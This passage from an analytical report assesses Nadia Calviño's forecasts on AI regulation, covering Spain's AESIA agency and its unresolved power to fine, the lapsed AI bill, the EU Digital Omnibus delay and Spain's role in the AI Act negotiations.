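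She also welcomed the Commission's "omnibus proposals", which amend several laws at once to simplify them. She was not endorsing a delay to the AI Act, because the Commission first proposed that in the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, after she spoke.

When Calviño opened the EIB's forum in March 2026, she called for a large internal market "without barriers or different regulations". On 12 June she told the finance ministers who govern the bank that it was removing extra reporting requirements for its clients, and that its staff were assessing the biggest AI projects it had ever financed. Four days later, at a competition forum in Brussels, she said that the bank "fully embraces" the Commission's simplification agenda, but that EU regulation and competition policy still had "a critical role to play" in breaking down dominant positions and helping European companies grow.

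As a minister in 2023, Calviño mainly wanted rules to protect citizens' rights and win their trust. By June 2026 she was presenting regulation as a way to open markets to European firms. The two aims are compatible. She did not discuss the AI Act in any of these three speeches, even though the EU was about to postpone the Act's most demanding part.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Council gave final approval to the amendment in late June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems such as recruitment software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

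The delay conflicts with Calviño's advice to set standards as soon as possible so that companies can adapt. A firm that adapted in time for August 2026 spent its money early, while a competitor that waited gained 16 months or more, so repeated delays would encourage companies to wait.

But the delay fits her demand for proportionate rules. The official technical standards were still unfinished, so the Spanish guides had to stand in for them. Small firms need someone to tell them what is enough to comply, because they can't pay lawyers to interpret a vague duty as large companies can. Postponing the duties until that help exists is defensible by her own reasoning, and the Act still divides uses by risk. The delay does, however, cast doubt on her confidence that governments could produce workable standards early.

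It also postpones the real test of her claim that regulation and innovation go together. In March Calviño cited the bank's finding that European companies were adopting technologies such as AI as fast as American ones, but the high-risk duties did not yet apply to any of them.

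## Did Spain become a European leader in trustworthy AI, as she said it would?

Spain created an agency to supervise AI before there was a European law for it to enforce, and chaired the talks that produced that law. But by December 2026, Spanish law still gave the agency no clear power to fine anyone, while Germany had passed a law in July that included fines.

Calviño said at a press conference on 23 May 2023 that Spain had a "leadership position" in Europe. She cited the Charter of Digital Rights, the sandbox, AESIA, public spending on AI projects, Spain's upcoming presidency of the EU Council and an EU centre in Seville that studies algorithms. Much of this was still planned. AESIA had no statute yet, and the presidency was more than a month away, so her claim is best read as a forecast.

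### An agency before its law

The government had begun early. In December 2021, eight months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, Spain's budget law authorised it to promote a law creating the agency. A law on start-ups followed in December 2022, and the cabinet approved the agency's statute on 22 August 2023.

Spain hurried to set up the agency because it wanted an authority ready before EU rules required one, according to the preamble to the agency's statute, BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023). Under the Commission's proposal, each member state would have to choose a national authority to supervise AI, deal with the Commission and represent the country on a European board. The agency was also among the reforms in the Recovery Plan, and because EU recovery money depended on agreed reforms, this was probably a further incentive.

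Until the European rules applied, AESIA was to supervise companies that volunteered, using quality stamps. It would also run sandboxes and publish practical guides. Its powers to inspect and punish were to come from European law. Starting early gave officials time to learn the work, but they had to prepare while the text of that law was still changing.

The statute gives AESIA its own assets and autonomy over its management, but attaches it to the digital ministry through the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, whose office also promotes the technology. AESIA's own job is both to reduce the risks of AI and to encourage its development. This fits Calviño's belief that regulation and innovation go together, but the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently. An agency can do that from inside a ministry, but the arrangement will be harder to defend when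 AESIA has to investigate a system that the ministry has paid for.

### Sixteen bids and a building in A Coruña

Sixteen places competed to host the agency. In December 2022 the cabinet chose A Coruña, in Galicia, after a unanimous recommendation from its advisory committee. According to esmartcity.es, the government wanted to move public bodies out of the capital and attract skilled workers to a region that was losing population. It also valued the international research of Galician universities and possible cooperation with northern Portugal. These are sensible reasons for choosing a site, though most have little to do with supervising AI. The city provided a building, La Terraza.

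The statute gave the government three months to form the governing board, which would put the agency into operation. AESIA began work on site in February 2025, about 17 months after the statute was published. That was still roughly in time for the AI Act, whose first bans took effect the same month.

### Can AESIA fine anyone?

El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) states that AESIA has had full power since August 2025 to impose fines of up to €35 million. Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026), the notice presenting the government's AI bill, contradicts this. It explains that Spanish authorities can punish only under an act of parliament that defines the offences, the penalties and the procedure. The bill was meant to supply all three. A legal report by the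 data protection agency, the AEPD, on an earlier draft of the bill also treats these provisions as a requirement of Spanish law.

The ministry is more convincing here. The AI Act sets the maximum fines, but each country has to organise inspections and penalties itself. The Act's bans already bind companies in Spain, because an EU regulation applies directly. But AESIA lacks a secure legal basis for punishing a company that ignores them, and there was no sign by late 2026 that it had fined anyone.

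Under the bill, AESIA would be the main authority for AI in areas such as employment, education and biometrics (identifying people by their physical features). It would share this work with the data protection agency and the judges' governing council. Existing regulators would continue to oversee products such as toys, cars and medical devices. Fines would reach €35 million or 7% of turnover for the worst offences, and €500,000 or 0.5% for the mildest. Companies could reduce a fine by paying promptly or correcting the problem, and authorities would have to consider a firm's size. These provisions are close to the proportionality Calviño had asked for.

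The bill would also go beyond the AI Act by creating an inventory of the AI systems that the state administration uses in its procedures, including those that are not high-risk. This would help in cases such as the labour inspection model, because people could at least find out that the state was using one.

### The bill and the election

The government was slow to get the bill to parliament. ESMARTCITY reported in March 2025 that the cabinet had approved a first draft and would use an urgent procedure, but the final version took another 14 months. Congress sent the bill to its economy committee on 8 June 2026 and gave members until the end of the month to propose amendments, according to the official text, Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026). A dossier by the chamber's documentation service, Congreso de los Diputados'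 *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), shows that the bill was still in committee in August.

Spain then held a general election on 29 November. Under the rules of Congress, pending bills lapse when the chamber is dissolved, so this one almost certainly has. It might have struggled to pass anyway, because organic laws, which cover matters such as fundamental rights, need an absolute majority in Congress, and the government rarely had a dependable one. Europa Press' *El Gobierno pierde en el Congreso su decimocuarto decreto ley* (2026) counted 42 defeats on legislation for the Socialists in that parliament.

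The day after the election, Europa Press' *PP y Vox pueden chocar por las subvenciones al cine* (2026) discussed a possible government of the conservative People's Party and the far-right Vox. Any new government will have to present its own bill, because EU law still requires Spain to have penalties. A week before the vote, Europa Press' *¿Cómo abordan la IA los partidos en sus programa electorales?* (2026) reported that the programmes of both parties and the Socialists included AI.

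Calviño had left the government well before the first draft, so she was not responsible for the delay. It still weakens her forecast, which depended on her successors finishing the work.

### Advice instead of enforcement

AESIA has been more active as an adviser. It publishes the guides that came out of the sandbox, and in September 2026 it and the government's delegation in Galicia organised AI training for the state security forces, according to Código Cero's *AESIA e Delegación do Goberno impulsan a formación en IA* (2026). The security forces are a useful audience because police use of AI was among the most disputed subjects in the AI Act talks.

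The same month, officials from Poland and Lithuania came to A Coruña for advice on applying the Act, which is perhaps the best evidence for Spanish leadership. But Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026) reported that the visit was part of an EU project called "Improving the implementation of the AI Act in Poland, Lithuania and Spain". Given that name, the project was presumably meant to improve Spain's own implementation too.

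AESIA's director, Alberto Gago, speaks much as Calviño did. According to Código Cero's *A AESIA alíase coas empresas para converter a IA nun motor* (2026), he said in October that regulation "must become a competitive advantage and not a barrier to innovation". An agency that advises but does not fine can easily keep good relations with companies. It is unknown whether companies will still see AESIA as a partner after its first large penalty.

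### The centre in Seville

Calviño called the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency the embryo of a European AI agency. The Commission opened it in Seville in April 2023, a month before her press conference. It belongs to the Commission's research service, which already had a site in the city, so Spain hosted the centre but did not run it.

The centre supports a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Its specialists help the Commission examine how the largest platforms and search engines recommend, rank and remove content. For example, lawyers need technical help to establish whether a video app's recommendation system pushes harmful material to teenagers. This work relates to Calviño's own worries about social media and teenagers.

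Her prediction about Seville's future was wrong, however. The EU made the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, the supervisor of the most powerful general-purpose models. The office also coordinates with the national authorities, and a board of member states works to keep their practice consistent. Seville may contribute expertise, but it did not become the supervisor. Her prediction was not unreasonable in May 2023, because negotiators had not yet settled who would supervise these models.

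### What the money bought

Calviño also gave figures for public spending:

| Programme | Amount | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Five research consortia | €50 million | €10 million each |
| 217 business projects | €105 million | about €480,000 each |
| 13 regional projects | €260 million | €20 million each |

The three programmes total €415 million. Calviño said that 70% of the beneficiaries were small firms, which suggests that the money reached beyond the large technology companies. But because 70% is the share of recipients rather than of the money, a few big firms could still have received much of the funding.

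These figures measure money awarded, not how many of the 217 projects led to a product that anyone uses or how many would have gone ahead without a grant. Calviño gave no results, and in May 2023 it was too early for most of the projects to have any. A fair audit would compare the firms that won grants with similar firms that narrowly missed them.

The figures are also weak evidence of leadership in *trustworthy* AI, because most of the money paid for building and using AI and very little went to ethics and regulation. A country could spend all of it well and still supervise AI poorly.

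Sources disagree even on the size of the first strategy. The government announced €600 million for 2021 to 2023, but El Cronista, reporting on the later strategy, put the first at €500 million for 2023 to 2026. The later strategy's €1.5 billion was also an allocation. In May 2026 the government's slides for the AI bill, La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), still listed "more than €1.5 billion" for deploying AI as a sign that Spain was a leader.

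### The presidency and the AI Act

The Council presidency was Spain's best chance to lead. The Diplomat in Spain reported that its aims included the AI Act and a global body to supervise AI. It got the AI Act as far as a political agreement.

The hardest dispute was over general-purpose models. A small company that builds a recruitment tool on such a model can't inspect how the developer trained it, so the company can't comply if the law puts every duty on it. This is the main argument for binding rules on the developers. France, Germany and Italy resisted such rules because they feared burdening Europe's few developers of large models before those developers could catch up with American ones.

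The December 2023 agreement followed the pattern of Spain's tiered duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and give information to the companies that build on it. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The codes that France, Germany and Italy had wanted remained only as a way for developers to show that they meet the legal duties.

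The result was therefore closer to Spain's proposal than to theirs. This doesn't show that Spain caused it, because the European Parliament also wanted binding rules and could have refused a deal without them. Spain also built on earlier work, as the governments had agreed their common position in December 2022, under the Czech presidency, and Parliament had settled its own by June 2023.

Spain's contribution was to find a compromise in the time available. If the talks had failed in December, Belgium, which held the presidency next, would have had only a few months before the European elections in June 2024. Belgium might still have reached a deal, but there was a real risk of a long delay.

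Artigas, as chief negotiator, deserves most of the credit within the Spanish government. Calviño spent much of the presidency on economic policy. Crónica Económica reported that she addressed one competition event by video because she was chairing a meeting of the EU's finance ministers in Luxembourg that day. In the video, she called for an AI framework that encouraged innovation and protected European rights, and said again that Spain had a leading position.

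She also said there that companies able to process millions of data points may face so little uncertainty that they lose the incentive to take risks, which would hurt consumers. This is one of her few statements about AI that reflect her earlier years in competition policy.

Spain kept some influence after Calviño left. It proposed the 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes after the chatbot Grok produced nude images of women and minors. This is a clearer case of Spanish leadership than the original Act, because Spain was acting on its own behalf rather than chairing the talks.

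### Madrid and the global body

Spain also used the presidency to bring together other governments and experts. In November 2023 Madrid hosted the assembly of the European AI Alliance, a forum the Commission set up for companies, researchers and civil society to discuss AI policy. That month twelve countries from Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean also signed a declaration there on AI cooperation and more compatible rules.

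The declaration suited Spain, which has closer ties with Latin America than most EU members. It also gave some substance to Calviño's argument that national rules were not enough. But it was not binding, and neither the United States nor China was part of it, so it did little to address her worry about a race between powers.

The global supervisor did not come about. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 independent experts and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel first met on 3 March 2026, and the Spanish government lists the meeting among its credentials. The panel's members assess evidence and advise policymakers, but they cannot inspect a company or order it to change a model.

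### How Spain compares

La Moncloa describes Spain as the first European country with an AI supervisory agency. Several neighbours had caught up in law by August 2026, or passed it, as the Congreso de los Diputados dossier shows:

| Country | National law for applying the AI Act, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Germany | Law of 28 July 2026 names the authorities, provides for sandboxes and sets penalties |
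| Ireland | Authorities named in July 2025; bill for an independent AI office and penalties before parliament |
| Italy | General AI law of September 2025; decree on the authorities' powers under parliamentary review |
| Spain | Agency statute of August 2023; bill on powers and penalties in committee |
| France | Provisions in a wider bill on EU law, still before parliament |

Germany started later than Spain but was the first of the two to pass its law, which is the more important step, and that law already took account of the Digital Omnibus. Spain has an agency with some practical experience, but its bill has probably lapsed. A job applicant rejected by an unlawful system is probably better off in Germany, provided that the authorities there use their powers.

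There is less evidence on investment and use. When he presented the bill in May 2026, Óscar López, the digital minister, called Spain a "world leader" in developing, adopting and regulating AI, citing studies by Stanford University and Microsoft. The government's slides put Spain seventh in the world in Stanford's ranking of AI progress. That is a strong result for a country of its size, but the ranking covers AI in general and doesn't measure whether the systems are safe or fair.

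López also mentioned two EU-backed AI computing centres, a proposed gigafactory, and ALIA, a public AI model in Spanish. These show that Spain has invested and can compete for European projects. Use by companies looks more modest. According to a headline on El Plural's site, 11.4% of Spanish firms use AI. Individuals may use AI much more than their employers do, so Spain can rank high in one study and have a low figure in another. But with so few firms using AI, it is hard to call Spanish business a world leader in adoption.
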